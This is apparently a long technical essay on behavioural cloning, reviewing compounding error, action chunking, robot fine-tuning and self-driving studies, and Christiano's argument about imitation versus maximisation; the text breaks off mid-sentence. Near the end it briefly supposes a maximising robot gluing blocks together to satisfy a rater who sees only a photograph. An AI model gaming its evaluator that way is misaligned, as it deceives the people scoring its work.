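The exponential bound for stable systems covers clones whose actions depend only on the current state, vary smoothly with it, and include either no random noise or the same noise in every state. If any one of these restrictions is dropped, the construction behind the bound no longer works. Suppose each step multiplies an error by either 1.2 or −1.2, and the clone has no information about which. A clone that chooses between the two possible corrections at random, with equal probability, removes the error completely half the time and multiplies it by 2.4 otherwise. After ten steps, the chance that any error remains is about 1 in 1,000, but any remaining error is more than 6,000 times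 its original size. The average error still grows by 20% a step, nearly all of it in very rare runs. Choosing at random is therefore worthwhile if the possible damage has a limit, but not otherwise.

Diffusion policies can represent this kind of choice. To train one, engineers add random noise to recorded actions, and a network learns to remove it. In use, the policy starts from pure noise and removes it over several passes to produce an action, so it can produce two quite different actions in the same situation. Engineers usually justify diffusion policies as a way to copy people who do a task in several ways, since averaging steering left and steering right round an obstacle would cause a collision. Simchowitz and colleagues suggest that these policies may help even when the demonstrator does the task in only one way. In their theory, however, a broad class of smooth policies with state-dependent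 randomness still has errors that shrink more slowly than the training error as data accumulate.

Action chunking is simpler. The policy predicts the next k actions from one observation, and the robot carries out some or all of them before the policy receives another. During a chunk, the clone's errors can't affect its next commands, and a stable system damps those errors. In the simulation, chunking avoided the exponential growth. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) trace the technique in its present form to two robot-learning systems, ACT and Diffusion Policy. They report that nearly every large robot policy since ACT has used it.

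Another approach is to divide each command's range into bins. This makes the actions discrete, so the clone can again be trained with log loss. The clone then executes a representative value from the bin, which differs slightly from what the demonstrator did, and more data can't remove that error. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* proves that the error's effect grows only polynomially with the horizon if the dynamics are stable and the binned policy is probabilistically smooth, meaning that a small change of state is unlikely to change the chosen action. A deterministic policy that is smooth in the usual sense can still compound its errors exponentially.

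### Why chunking helps

One possible explanation for why chunking helps is that a robot that looks only every ten steps makes a tenth as many decisions, so it has fewer chances to go wrong. Lazzati and colleagues tested this with "delayed" policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on the camera image from k steps earlier. These policies make as many decisions as an ordinary policy and seem strictly worse informed.

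Their theory predicts that a delay should help as much as a chunk. Suppose that the machine passes errors on without enlarging them, and that the policy's command shifts by as much as the state it sees. If the state is off by one unit, the command is off by another, so the total error can double every step, giving 2^H. With a chunk or delay of k steps, the command errors come from an older and smaller error in the state, and the total grows by a factor of at most k + 1 every k steps:

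$$\text{loss} \;\lesssim\; (k+1)^{H/k}\,\varepsilon$$

For H = 100, the factor is about 10^30 without a delay, 26 billion for k = 10 and 2,601 for k = 50. The bound assumes the policy can predict the demonstrator well k steps ahead, which becomes harder as k grows. If each command specifies a position to move to instead of a change in position, the factors are only about H² without chunking and H²/k with it.

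Lazzati and colleagues then trained diffusion policies on two simulated benchmarks. Libero has 50 human demonstrations per task, and Robomimic (2021) has demonstrations by proficient operators. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts, with the best chunk length or delay in each case. "Random delay" means the policy draws a new delay at every step, and "ensemble" means several separately trained chunking policies used together.

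| Benchmark | One action at a time | Chunking | Fixed delay | Random delay | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 tasks) | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 | 94.1 |
| Libero-10 (10 tasks) | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 | 90.6 |
| Robomimic Can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 | 98.5 |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 | 88.3 |
| Robomimic Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 | 41.5 |
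| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 | 87.6 |

On Libero, policies that acted on old information did about as well as chunking, so making fewer decisions can't be the main reason chunking helps. On Robomimic, a fixed delay did worse than chunking, but a random delay nearly matched it. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that a chunking policy works partly as an ensemble. It has learned to predict each action from many moments in the past, and mixing these predictions makes it more robust. They found the same order on a real arm that put a carrot in a bowl, took bread out of a toaster and put sushi in a cup, with 50 demonstrations and 50 trials per task. Policies that chose one action at a time did poorly, a fixed delay helped, and a random delay matched or beat chunking.

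Human timing is another part of the explanation. In one Libero task, the demonstrator reaches a drawer handle and pauses for several steps before pulling. Nothing visible changes during the pause, so a policy based only on the current image has no information about how long it has waited. If the person always waits ten steps, such a policy can at best start pulling with probability 0.1 at each step. It then pulls immediately in 10% of runs, perhaps before it has a grip, and is still waiting after 20 steps in another 12%. The demonstrator's behaviour is non-Markovian, meaning that it depends on more than the current state, so a model that uses only the current state is misspecified however much data it is trained on. A policy given an older image, from before the pause, can time the pull much better.

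However, Lazzati and colleagues found little correlation between how non-Markovian a task's demonstrations were and how much chunking helped. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, tested the two explanations against each other in a more controlled setting. They wrote programs that imitate features of human demonstrations, including narrow paths, smooth variation, and occasional mistakes and recoveries. The programs generate up to 200,000 simulated steps a second, so the learner could train on an endless stream of new demonstrations, and a shortage of data could not explain any failures. Policies that chose one action at a time still failed almost completely on two tasks, one with a block and one based on the Tower of Hanoi, while policies that committed to 25 actions at a time did well.

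Park and Levine then made the demonstrations Markovian by having the program make a new plan at every step, so that no intention carried over. The gap between the two kinds of policy shrank but didn't close. Hidden intentions therefore explain part of chunking's benefit, and compounding error probably explains much of the rest. A randomly delayed policy again did well, though not as well as chunking, and the control rate may explain the difference. These simulations ran at 50 commands a second, and Lazzati and colleagues had found that delayed policies stop performing as well as chunked ones at 50 to 60 commands a second, perhaps because people update their movements far less often than that.

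Lazzati and colleagues report that their trained diffusion policies seldom took distinct actions in the same situation. The kind of randomness that avoids the lower bound is therefore probably not what makes these policies work on real robots.

### Validation loss and task success

Engineers usually judge a clone by its validation loss, its prediction error on recordings held back from training. They normally stop training when this loss starts to rise, because the model is then overfitting. But robot policies often keep getting better at their tasks after that point. Mandlekar and colleagues reported this in 2021 in the study that introduced Robomimic, and Park and Levine reproduced it with 10,000 and 30,000 simulated demonstrations on two tasks. The policy with the lowest validation loss succeeded much less often than the one at the end of training.

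Policies with nearly the same loss can also perform very differently. Park and Levine trained several policies on the same endless stream of data and changed only the scale of the inputs, for example by multiplying the position coordinates by 10 or 0.1. The inputs carried the same information and the policies' losses were almost indistinguishable, but their success rates differed substantially. The error on states that the policy itself had reached predicted success better than the loss did. Park and Levine could measure this error because their program could supply the right action in any state. Giving policies a history of past states lowered the loss but also lowered the success rate.

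On two tasks, policies trained on 30,000 or 50,000 demonstrations did slightly but significantly worse than policies trained on 10,000 from the same source, and making the model four times as large didn't remove the difference. Park and Levine have no firm explanation. One suggestion they make is that an overfitted policy closely follows the nearest recorded run, which keeps it in situations the demonstrations cover.

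Experiments with policies that consult the recordings directly give this some support. In *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning*, Pfeifer, Pronovost and colleagues (2026) built a policy that looks up the recorded states most similar to the current one, predicts an action from each, and averages the predictions. It beat standard cloning by 15% to 46% with the same demonstrations. Pfeifer and colleagues attribute the improvement to the averaging, which stops the policy from changing its commands erratically between recorded states, so the result doesn't establish that overfitting itself is useful.

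### Corrections and reinforcement learning

Some of the strongest results on real robots come from methods that start with cloning and then let the robot practise. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto et al., 2025) describes one such method from the company Physical Intelligence. The model takes camera images and a written instruction, and outputs chunks of motor commands for two arms at 50 commands a second. It trains first on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots, then on demonstrations of the specific task. The robot then attempts the task repeatedly. People label each attempt as a success or a failure, and on some attempts an expert takes over to correct a mistake.

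A second network learns from these labels to predict how many steps remain until success. The system marks an action "positive" if it improves this prediction by more than a set threshold, and "negative" otherwise. It always marks expert corrections "positive". The policy then trains on all the data, with the mark as an additional input. When the robot is in use, the engineers set the mark to "positive". The policy still learns by predicting recorded actions, but the marks indicate which ones led towards success.

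Practice more than doubled successes per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model after training on the task's demonstrations alone. Success rates reached 90% or more on every task except the varied laundry, which Amin and colleagues scored on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts each, without corrections, raised successes per hour by 50%. The robot practised assembling cardboard boxes in two rounds of 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections, and then folded and labelled a box within ten minutes in about 90% of attempts. In a longer trial, a robot made espresso for 13 hours.

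The corrections work less well in practice than DAgger's theory assumes. Amin and colleagues observe that taking over from a moving robot is disruptive, that even experts correct inconsistently, and that corrections do little to make a robot faster. They use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and leave finer improvements to the robot's own practice.

In one test, a shirt counted as folded only if the collar was centred and faced up. Amin and colleagues laid the shirt out in a way that often led the policy trained on demonstrations to fold it wrongly. After two rounds of 600 attempts, without corrections or new demonstrations, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. A person judged each finished shirt, which gave the robot new information that a record of the demonstrator's movements doesn't contain.

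## Evidence from self-driving cars

Driving is a good test of whether accurate prediction leads to good performance, because researchers can measure both in the same policy. In an open-loop test, they show the policy recorded scenes and compare its steering or planned path with what the human driver did next. In a closed-loop test, the policy drives on a road or in a simulator, so each scene it meets depends on its earlier steering. Engineers have found for years that the policies with the best open-loop results often don't have the best closed-loop results, as they would if accurate prediction were enough. The cars that drove well had usually learned from something besides recordings of good driving.

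### ALVINN

ALVINN was a small neural network that steered a converted Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau's 1989 paper *ALVINN* describes how it was trained at first without a human demonstrator, on 1,200 computer-drawn pictures of roads for which a program worked out the correct steering. On new pictures, the network's steering was within two steps of the correct answer, on a 45-step scale, about 90% of the time. It then drove the van along a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second. Pomerleau hoped to train it on a person's driving, but warned that examples of accurate driving would not be enough, because the network also had to learn how to return to the middle of the road after a mistake.

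Two years later, the network was trained on a person's steering. Pomerleau explains in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that software made 14 extra versions of each camera image, in which the van seemed to be up to 1.75 metres left or right of its real position. The software also adjusted the driver's steering for each version to correct for the shift. Fourteen of every fifteen new training images therefore showed a situation the driver had not been in, paired with steering the driver had not done. After about five minutes of training on a person driving at 4 miles per hour, the network could steer at 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, for up to half a mile.

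The network trained on a regularly updated set of 200 images. Each cycle replaced the ten images for which the network already predicted the steering best, so that a long straight stretch wouldn't erase what it had learned about bends. Each cycle also replaced five images at random, because otherwise the set would have slowly filled with examples of the driver's momentary steering errors, which the network could never learn to predict.

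Pomerleau's papers don't report how the van drove without the shifted images, so it is unknown how much those images helped. But ALVINN is poor evidence that recordings of human driving are sufficient on their own, since most of its training data consisted of simulated mistakes paired with computed corrections.

### NVIDIA's car and ChauffeurNet

In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues at NVIDIA took the same approach with a far larger network and about 72 hours of recorded driving. Their car carried three cameras side by side. The outer two photographed the road as it would look from a car that had drifted, and software added further shifts and rotations. The training label for each of these images was a steering command that would bring the car back into position within two seconds.

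They first tested the network in a simulator built from recorded video. The simulator counted an intervention whenever the car strayed more than a metre from the centre line, and charged six seconds for each one, as the time a person would need to take over and recentre the car:

$$\text{autonomy} = \left(1 - \frac{6 \times \text{interventions}}{\text{elapsed seconds}}\right) \times 100$$

The simulator's formula counts six seconds for each intervention, so ten interventions in ten minutes give a score of 90%. It counts a slow drift the same as a swerve towards a lorry. The road tests measured the share of time for which the car steered itself, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. That share was about 98% on a typical drive in New Jersey, and the car also covered ten miles of a divided highway without help. The paper gives few other details of the road tests. If each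 intervention counted as six seconds, 98% would mean one every five minutes, which is far too often for a car to do without a driver.

In *ChauffeurNet*, a Waymo study, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) made the task easier for plain cloning. A separate perception system supplied a top-down drawing of the road, traffic lights and other vehicles, so the network didn't have to interpret camera images. A separate controller turned the network's planned path into steering and braking. The researchers trained the network on about 30 million examples, or roughly 60 days of continuous driving, and reported that this was still not enough for complex situations.

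ChauffeurNet (Bansal et al., 2018) changed behavioural cloning in two ways. First, it displaced the middle of some recorded paths and fitted a smooth curve back to the original, which produced examples of a car returning from a bad position. Some of these altered paths ran off the road or into other vehicles. Second, it added losses that penalised planning to hit something or leave the road, and it ignored the human path in some training examples so that only the other losses counted. The resulting policy drove a real car at a test site.

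The penalties supply information that the recordings lack. If one plan stops a metre short of a parked car and another hits it, but both lie equally far from the path the human took, the imitation loss is the same for both. Good drivers' recordings contain almost no collisions, so a model can learn little from them about how much worse a collision is than stopping early.

### Causal confusion

A clone can also go wrong by relying on something that predicts the demonstrator's action without causing it. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* reports that ALVINN did this on a poorly marked dirt road with a ditch along the right-hand side. The network drove well in the direction it had trained in, but on the way back it swerved from side to side because it had learned to steer mainly by the ditch, which was now on the left.

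De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) named the problem in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. In their main example, a camera inside the car films both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. Suppose the recording has 1,000 frames, ten per second, and the driver brakes for five pedestrians, for two seconds each time. The light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. A policy that brakes whenever the light is on is 99% accurate, because it is wrong only in the ten frames where the driver starts or stops braking. A policy that looks for pedestrians but misjudges 3% of the frames makes three times as many errors, so training favours the first policy.

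When the first policy drives, the dashboard light comes on only if the policy has already braked, so the policy never starts braking. If it instead chooses actions at random with the recorded frequencies, it starts braking about once every 18 seconds, whether or not anyone is in the road. Covering the dashboard removes information and increases the prediction error, but it makes the car safer.

A learner that recognised pedestrians perfectly wouldn't have this problem. It would make no errors by relying on pedestrians, so training would lead it to use them rather than the light. Learners rely on the light because recognising pedestrians is hard, so causal confusion results partly from their inability to represent the demonstrator's policy.

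De Haan and colleagues produced the same effect in Atari games by displaying the player's previous action on the screen. Clones trained with this extra information predicted the player's actions well but played worse. To fix this, they trained a network that could work with any subset of the inputs, then found the right subset by consulting the demonstrator or letting the network play. Both methods need information from outside the recordings.

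A car's own recent motion can mislead a network much as the brake light does. Bansal and colleagues point out that a network given the car's past positions may learn to stop at a stop sign only if the car is already slowing down. This works in the recordings because the human driver always slowed down first, but when the network drives, no human begins to slow the car, so it drives past the sign. The researchers hid the past positions in half of the training examples to prevent this.

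In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, Santana and colleagues (2019) found that cloned drivers in the CARLA simulator would stop and then fail to move off again. A human driver who waits 30 seconds at a red light produces hundreds of frames in which the car stays still, and only one or two in which it starts. A network can therefore predict nearly all of these frames correctly by staying stopped whenever the car is stopped. They reduced the problem by training the network to estimate the car's speed from the camera image as well, which made it rely more on what the camera showed of the surroundings.

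### Demonstrators who see more than the learner

In simulators the demonstrator is often a program that has the exact position and speed of everything on the map, while the learner has only cameras and other sensors. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) examines the effect of this difference in the CARLA simulator. The usual demonstrator program brakes for pedestrians whom the learner's cameras can't see. It also passes close to other cars, which is safe for a program with their exact speeds but dangerous for a learner that has to estimate them.

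Nguyen and colleagues limited the demonstrator to what the learner could reasonably detect. The new demonstrator ignores people outside the camera's view, slows down at night and in heavy rain, and leaves more room for oncoming cars when it turns across traffic. They then trained the same learner on the same amount of data. The learner's score on a benchmark of 36 routes, each about two kilometres long, rose by about half, from 22.5 to 34.1. On 220 short routes of about 150 metres, it rose from 83.6 to 84.9. The demonstrator's score on the long routes stayed at 73, so the learner improved there without the demonstrator driving any better.

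The learner also tended to steer straight at the next point marked by its navigation system, sometimes ignoring traffic in between. Changing the network and giving it three points instead of one raised the score on the long routes to 42.1. But the car then strayed from its route more often, because steering towards the next point had also helped it return after drifting. A feature can therefore be a poor guide to the demonstrator's behaviour and still help the clone recover from its own errors.

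With more data and better sensors, the learner reached 62 on the long routes. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the remaining gap largely to cloning itself, especially compounding error and an inability to return to the route, though they did not test this. On the short routes, the learner came within two points of the demonstrator's score but completed only 87% of them without an infraction, compared with the demonstrator's 97%. The score multiplies penalties and gives credit for distance covered, so a mistake near the end of a short route lowers it only slightly.

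### Accurate planners that drive badly

As with robot policies, the driving planner that predicts best is often not the one that drives best. *Sequence of Expert* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used nuPlan, a benchmark made from recorded driving, to compare copies of a planner called Pluto from successive passes through its training data. The copy from pass 24 scored best in open-loop tests. In closed-loop tests, where the planner controls the car, the best copy came from pass 23 when the surrounding traffic replayed its recorded movements, and from pass 18 when the traffic reacted to the car. Open-loop scores rose steadily during training, while closed-loop scores jumped up and down.

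Training from a different random seed also changes how a model drives. Codevilla and colleagues reported large differences in success rate between runs that differed only in the seed, particularly with other traffic on the road. Li and colleagues tested four planners that differed only in the seed. Their scores were within about 2 points of each other in every type of scenario when the planners were tested only on prediction, but differed by more than 10 points in some types when they drove.

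Li and colleagues used these differences by having two planners from separate training runs alternate, each planning one step at a time. Of 1,118 test scenarios, 23 ended in a collision whichever planner drove alone, and another 39 ended in a collision with only one of the two. When the planners alternated, they crashed in all 23 of the first group but in only 9 of the 39. They also crashed in 4 scenarios that both had handled alone. Most of the 39 collisions were therefore avoidable with what the two networks had already learned. For example, one planner would drift towards a parked vehicle, and the other would stop the drift before it caused a crash.

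The nuPlan results also include two simple planners. PDM-Open plans from the centre line of the lane and the car's past motion. These inputs suit open-loop tests, but PDM-Open scores about 54 out of 100 when it controls the car. PDM-Closed, a set of hand-written rules, scores about 93 when traffic replays its recorded movements and 92 when traffic reacts. Pluto without its own safety rules scores 89 with replayed traffic and 78 with reactive traffic.

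Newer models have not closed the gap. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., 2026) tested six leading driving models on ordinary turns at junctions. Four of them have scores on NAVSIM, a popular benchmark in which a model makes a four-second plan from a recorded scene. A later version adds a second plan, made from a view near where the human driver was four seconds later. Neither version makes a model deal with a view that its own plan produced. The four models' plans succeeded on 86% to 95% of NAVSIM's turns. All six models then drove 269 turns in three photorealistic simulators and passed 36% on average, under a more lenient rule that allowed them to cross lane markings and run red lights.

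The table gives the NAVSIM score and the percentage of turns passed in each simulator. "Gao's policy" is a model that Gao and colleagues trained partly on its own driving.

| Driver | NAVSIM score | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 13 | 38 | 54 |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9 | 33 | 68 |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 19 | 13 | 42 |
| garage | 88.6 | 54 | 41 | 51 |
| Gao's policy | 88.5 | 76 | 56 | 47 |
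| Replay of the human drive | 94.6 | 100 | 89 | 88 |

The two learned drivers with the lowest NAVSIM scores passed the most turns on AlpaSim and Odyssey. Both had trained in AlpaSim, which gave them an advantage there, but neither was developed on Odyssey. Some of the learned drivers compared also trained on scores for their planned paths, so not all are plain clones, but most learned from situations a human driver had reached.

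To trace how the turns fail, Gao and colleagues also started each turn on HUGSIM from eight slightly different positions. Most models passed some turns from one start and failed them from another. Ten metres before the junction, the cars that later failed mostly looked like those that later passed. Inside the junction, a heading error of a few degrees grew. Turning the car by 4 degrees at the entrance, in the direction each model was vulnerable to, made three models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise passed. A sideways shift of 5 centimetres caused one failure in 176 runs. When the researchers rotated the plans on failed turns by the car's current heading error, typically less than 2 degrees, about half of those turns succeeded. Rotating the plans by the same amounts in random directions made almost none succeed.

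One measurement compares a policy's error in situations the demonstrator encountered with its error in situations the policy itself reached, two rates that the theory of compounding error distinguishes. Inside junctions, garage's plan strayed more than half a metre from the human path in 2% to 3% of frames when the car was where the human had been, and in 12% when garage was driving. On straight roads, most models corrected their drift, and on Odyssey four of them passed 87% to 91% of straight stretches the same length as the turns. Low prediction error on the recordings was therefore a fairly reliable indicator of driving performance on straight roads but a poor one at junctions.

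Driving can also improve while the predictions stay the same. In *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) left a trained planner unchanged and added a program that adjusted its plans to make progress and avoid other vehicles, then checked the adjusted plans for predicted collisions before the car followed them. On the 220 short CARLA routes, the driving score rose from 42.3 to 55.9, and collisions fell from 117 to 97.

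### Training on the policy's own driving

*Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually direct measure of what a policy gains from practice. The starting point was openpilot, a driver-assistance model already used on public roads, which keeps its lane and follows the car ahead but can't turn at junctions. The researchers trained 5% of its parameters, first on human recordings and then on its own driving in the AlpaSim simulator. For each situation the policy reached, a program with access to the map computed how to return to the path the human had driven. This is DAgger, with a program instead of a human supplying the corrections.

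The test had 433 scenes. A model scored zero in a scene if it left the road, strayed 4 metres from the route or caused a collision, and otherwise scored up to 1 for progress. The original model scored 0.377. Training on human recordings raised this to 0.766, and training on the policy's own driving raised it to 0.907. Most of the second improvement came in the first two of five rounds. When the final training left out the corrected examples from the policy's own driving, the score fell by 0.117, almost to its level after training on the human recordings.

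Longer training on the recordings produced the lowest open-loop error among the comparable versions, but it added 18 at-fault failures, and the change in the driving score was too small to distinguish from chance. Three other variants also had no clear effect on the score, and they added fewer failures, though at least 3 each. Two further variants had clearer effects. Directly imitating the human recordings of the training scenes lowered the score by 0.071, and removing a block of extra imitation examples raised it by 0.033. Gao and colleagues suggest that human recordings can mislead a car that has left the human's path because the recorded action belongs to a different position and a different moment in the traffic. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result because they used earlier versions of the policy and most had only one training run.

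The LaWanle study seems to have measured turns with the same or a very similar policy, so its results are not independent confirmation. The share of turns passed on AlpaSim rose from 19% to 51% after training on recordings, and to 76% after training on the policy's own driving. Over the whole training, the pass rate also rose from 11% to 56% on Odyssey and from 3% to 47% on HUGSIM, though the policy was not trained in either simulator. Without the examples from its own driving, the policy's pass rate was 9 to 15 percentage points lower, depending on the simulator.

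The policy improved only where it received corrections. The map program supplied corrections for steering but none for slowing down, and at-fault front collisions stayed at about 15 scenes before and after the practice. Without a hand-written rule that limits the car's speed according to the model's estimate of the vehicle ahead, front collisions rose to 76.

In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu, Tucker and colleagues (2022) at Waymo trained a policy to imitate more than 100,000 miles of human driving in cities. They combined this with reinforcement learning in simulation, which penalised collisions and leaving the road. They sorted the test scenes by how likely a collision was. Imitation alone did well in easy scenes, which the recordings covered well. In the hardest scenes, the combined method had over 38% fewer failures than imitation alone. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit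 of practice in simulation from that of the reward, since the policy received both at once.

### Coverage and scale

Defenders of imitation can reply that all this shows a fault in the data. ALVINN's training included shifted images and ChauffeurNet's included displaced paths, but both policies still learned to predict an action from a scene. The added examples helped because they covered situations that good drivers avoid. With enough varied recordings, a policy trained by plain behavioural cloning might learn to handle those situations too.

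*Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (Kieto, 2026) describes a small network trained on only 3.3 hours of driving. To collect the data, a program went through the starting points on two simulated maps, listed the possible turns at the next junction and recorded the simulator's autopilot making them. The clone drove for hours without a collision, both on routes from the training set and on others. These are Kieto's observations, not controlled measurements. The roads were empty, and the car received the exact position of its lane from the simulator's map. Each recording also began slightly off-centre, so the training data included some examples of recovery. The result shows that a clone can drive well in an easy task when its training data cover the possible situations carefully.

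*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel et al., 2025), from Waymo, used 500,000 hours of driving, around 350 times as much as ChauffeurNet. Larger models trained with more computing power predicted better, and their closed-loop results also improved. This is good evidence that scale helps with driving as well as prediction, but it doesn't establish that scaling up behavioural cloning alone would eventually produce acceptable driving.

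Other results suggest that the kind of data matters more than the amount. Codevilla and colleagues found that policies trained on 10 hours of demonstrations often matched or outperformed policies trained on 100 hours, because the additional hours mostly repeated common situations. Nguyen and colleagues tested their learner on long routes in a large simulated town. It scored 4.0 when its training data excluded the town and 14.7 when the data included it. A standard demonstrator program scored 58.5 there, so adding data from the town closed only about a fifth of the gap between the learner's lower score and the demonstrator's.

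Not every kind of invented mistake works. Altering human recordings to show the car slightly out of place helped Lao Siji, whose score fell by 0.063 when Gao and colleagues removed those recordings but kept all the examples from its own driving. In the LaWanle experiments, pushing the car off its line at junctions and teaching it to return had little value. The policy handled 23 of 27 such pushes, compared with 14 for a version trained equally long without them, but it passed no more ordinary turns on any of the three simulators and fewer on HUGSIM. It had learned to correct itself by following the navigation route, which on Odyssey can lie metres away from the lane, so the data meant to teach recovery had the ditch problem too.

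The coverage reply is probably right about what goes wrong, since the failures cluster in situations that the recordings lack. But it weakens the case for a guarantee, because every new situation needs a correct action, and in these studies that action came from a geometric formula, a map program or a reward for avoiding collisions, not from recordings of people driving well. More recordings might eventually include enough natural recoveries to replace these sources, but the amount required is unknown, and letting the policy drive finds the relevant situations much sooner. Collecting Lao Siji's own driving and training on it took about 36 hours on a single graphics processor.

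### What companies disclose

Companies with self-driving cars on the road publish only part of how they train them. The most specific account is *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025), which describes how comma.ai uses human driving data to train a policy inside a simulator, where its actions affect the situations it faces next. The company deployed policies trained this way in openpilot, its driver-assistance system, which requires human supervision.

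Waymo described its training in a company post in December 2025. The training uses a simulator to generate situations, a separate model called the critic to look for poor driving, and reinforcement learning. The post doesn't give enough detail to work out how much of the car's behaviour comes from imitation.

Li and colleagues name Tesla's Full Self-Driving system as a leading industrial example of imitation learning, but Tesla has not published a full description of how it trains the system or what additional checks it applies. No company that carries passengers without a driver appears to have said that it relies on behavioural cloning alone.

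## When the learner cannot do or know what the demonstrator does

Some of the driving clones did badly because they lacked their demonstrators' sensors. Other learners have a slower body than the demonstrator, or a network too small to reproduce everything the demonstrator does. These learners cannot copy the demonstrator exactly, so training selects the closest policy they can carry out, by whatever measure of closeness the engineers chose. That policy can perform badly even when the learner could have carried out a different one that performs well.

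### The block-stacking robot

In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, Christiano argues against imitation with the example of a robot that learns to stack blocks from a person. The person takes about 3 seconds and succeeds in 95% of attempts. In the other 5%, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can also stack the blocks, but it needs 10 seconds, and it can fail in a way that looks almost exactly like the person's failures. Anyone who wanted the blocks stacked would have the robot work slowly and succeed every time. But Christiano points out that, by many natural standards, the robot's best imitation of the person is to fail every time.

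The person never stacks slowly and the robot never stacks quickly, so failing is the only thing they both do. The person fails with probability 0.05 and the robot with probability q, so if each makes one attempt, they do the same thing with probability 0.05q. This probability is highest when q is 1, meaning the robot always fails.

Measures that compare whole distributions lead to much the same conclusion. The Jensen-Shannon divergence averages how far each of the two distributions is from their equal mixture. It ranges from 0 for identical behaviour to 0.693 for behaviour with no overlap. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event.

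| Robot's failure rate q | Chance of doing the same as the person | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Squared Hellinger distance | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.25% | 0.658 | 1.90 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 0.609 | 1.68 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 5% | 0.593 | 1.55 | 0.95 |

The robot that never fails ranks last on all four measures. Total variation gives the same score to every robot that fails at least 5% of the time, and the other three measures rank the robot that always fails first.

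Log loss is infinite for every q, because the robot gives no probability to quick stacking, which makes up 95% of the recordings. Real models seldom give exactly zero, so suppose that the robot's model gives quick stacking a fixed chance of one in a million. Each recorded success then costs 13.8 whatever else the policy does, and training can reduce only the loss on the recorded failures. The average loss is 13.27 for a robot that fails 5% of the time and 13.12 for one that practically always fails. (Christiano's own claim about the Kullback-Leibler divergence holds for the version that averages over the robot's behaviour, which is finite only if the robot always fails. Log loss minimises the version that averages over the person's.)

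Now suppose the recordings are labelled only "stacked" or "not stacked". The robot can match these exactly by succeeding 95% of the time, which brings all three distances in the table to zero. The robot's abilities haven't changed, but someone has decided that speed doesn't matter. With the finer labels, the formulas treated a slow stack and a collapsed pile as equally different from a quick stack. We can't tell from the recordings which differences matter, because that depends on what the blocks are for. If they stood on a conveyor belt that moved on every five seconds, a slow stack would be a failure too.

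Even with the right labels, a robot trained to minimise the distance between its behaviour and a person's will reproduce the person's failures. If the person drops one pile of blocks in twenty, the robot will learn to do the same. Training it to stack the blocks every time requires a score that ranks success above failure.

### Maximisation and near-optimal prediction

Christiano concludes that the sensible fallback is to maximise an objective, even if the aim is still to imitate. The system could use inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring what the person was trying to achieve and pursuing that. Or it could maximise a rater's score for how well its actions reproduce the intended behaviour. With a sensible objective, a robot using either approach would stack slowly and succeed.

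The cost is the promise that made the copycat attractive. A maximiser looks for whatever scores highest, including things the person would never do. If the rater sees only a photograph of the finished pile, a robot that glues the blocks together may score as well as one that stacks them. Christiano calls maximisation the only response "which we really understand at the moment", but still thinks it worth spending time on repairing direct imitation. (His "meeting halfway" proposal, which relies on a trained judge, is one attempt.)

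Michael Cohen, first author of *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, doubted that direct imitation needs this repair, arguing that a good approximation to optimal sequence prediction should be enough. Such a learner keeps many models of the person, gives more weight to those that predict the person's actions well, and acts on the weighted prediction. He granted that it might fail as the robot does if it had too little data or approximated badly, but argued that it would otherwise learn everything the person does that it is able to learn. He saw the complaint that the robot should simply stack the blocks as a wish for a different technology, a safe system that pursues goals, which would be better than imitation if anyone had it.

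Much of the disagreement depends on what kind of limit the learner has. If the person demonstrates by remote control through the robot's own arm, the recordings contain no 3-second stacks and the robot can make every movement in them. A program that imitates someone typing can likewise output any text the person can, but it may be unable to work out which text the person would produce. Cohen expected a limited predictor to make most of its errors on the person's quirks and fewer on whatever matters to the task. In Christiano's example, by contrast, the robot's limitation directly affects whether it succeeds.

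Cohen's reply also depends on what counts as a "good approximation", which can be measured with log loss. The clone's excess log loss is its loss beyond the demonstrator's own. The average total excess over a whole run is an upper bound on the squared Hellinger distance between clone and demonstrator, which ranges from 0 to 2. If that total is 0.01, the clone's behaviour is close to the demonstrator's. But an excess of only 0.001 per decision adds up to 1 over a thousand decisions, and a bound of 1 guarantees very little. A predictor can therefore look nearly optimal on each word and still have no useful guarantee for a long document.

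### How approximation errors grow with the horizon

When no available policy equals the demonstrator's, one can still ask how much worse the trained policy is than the best one available. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, put the question as an inequality:

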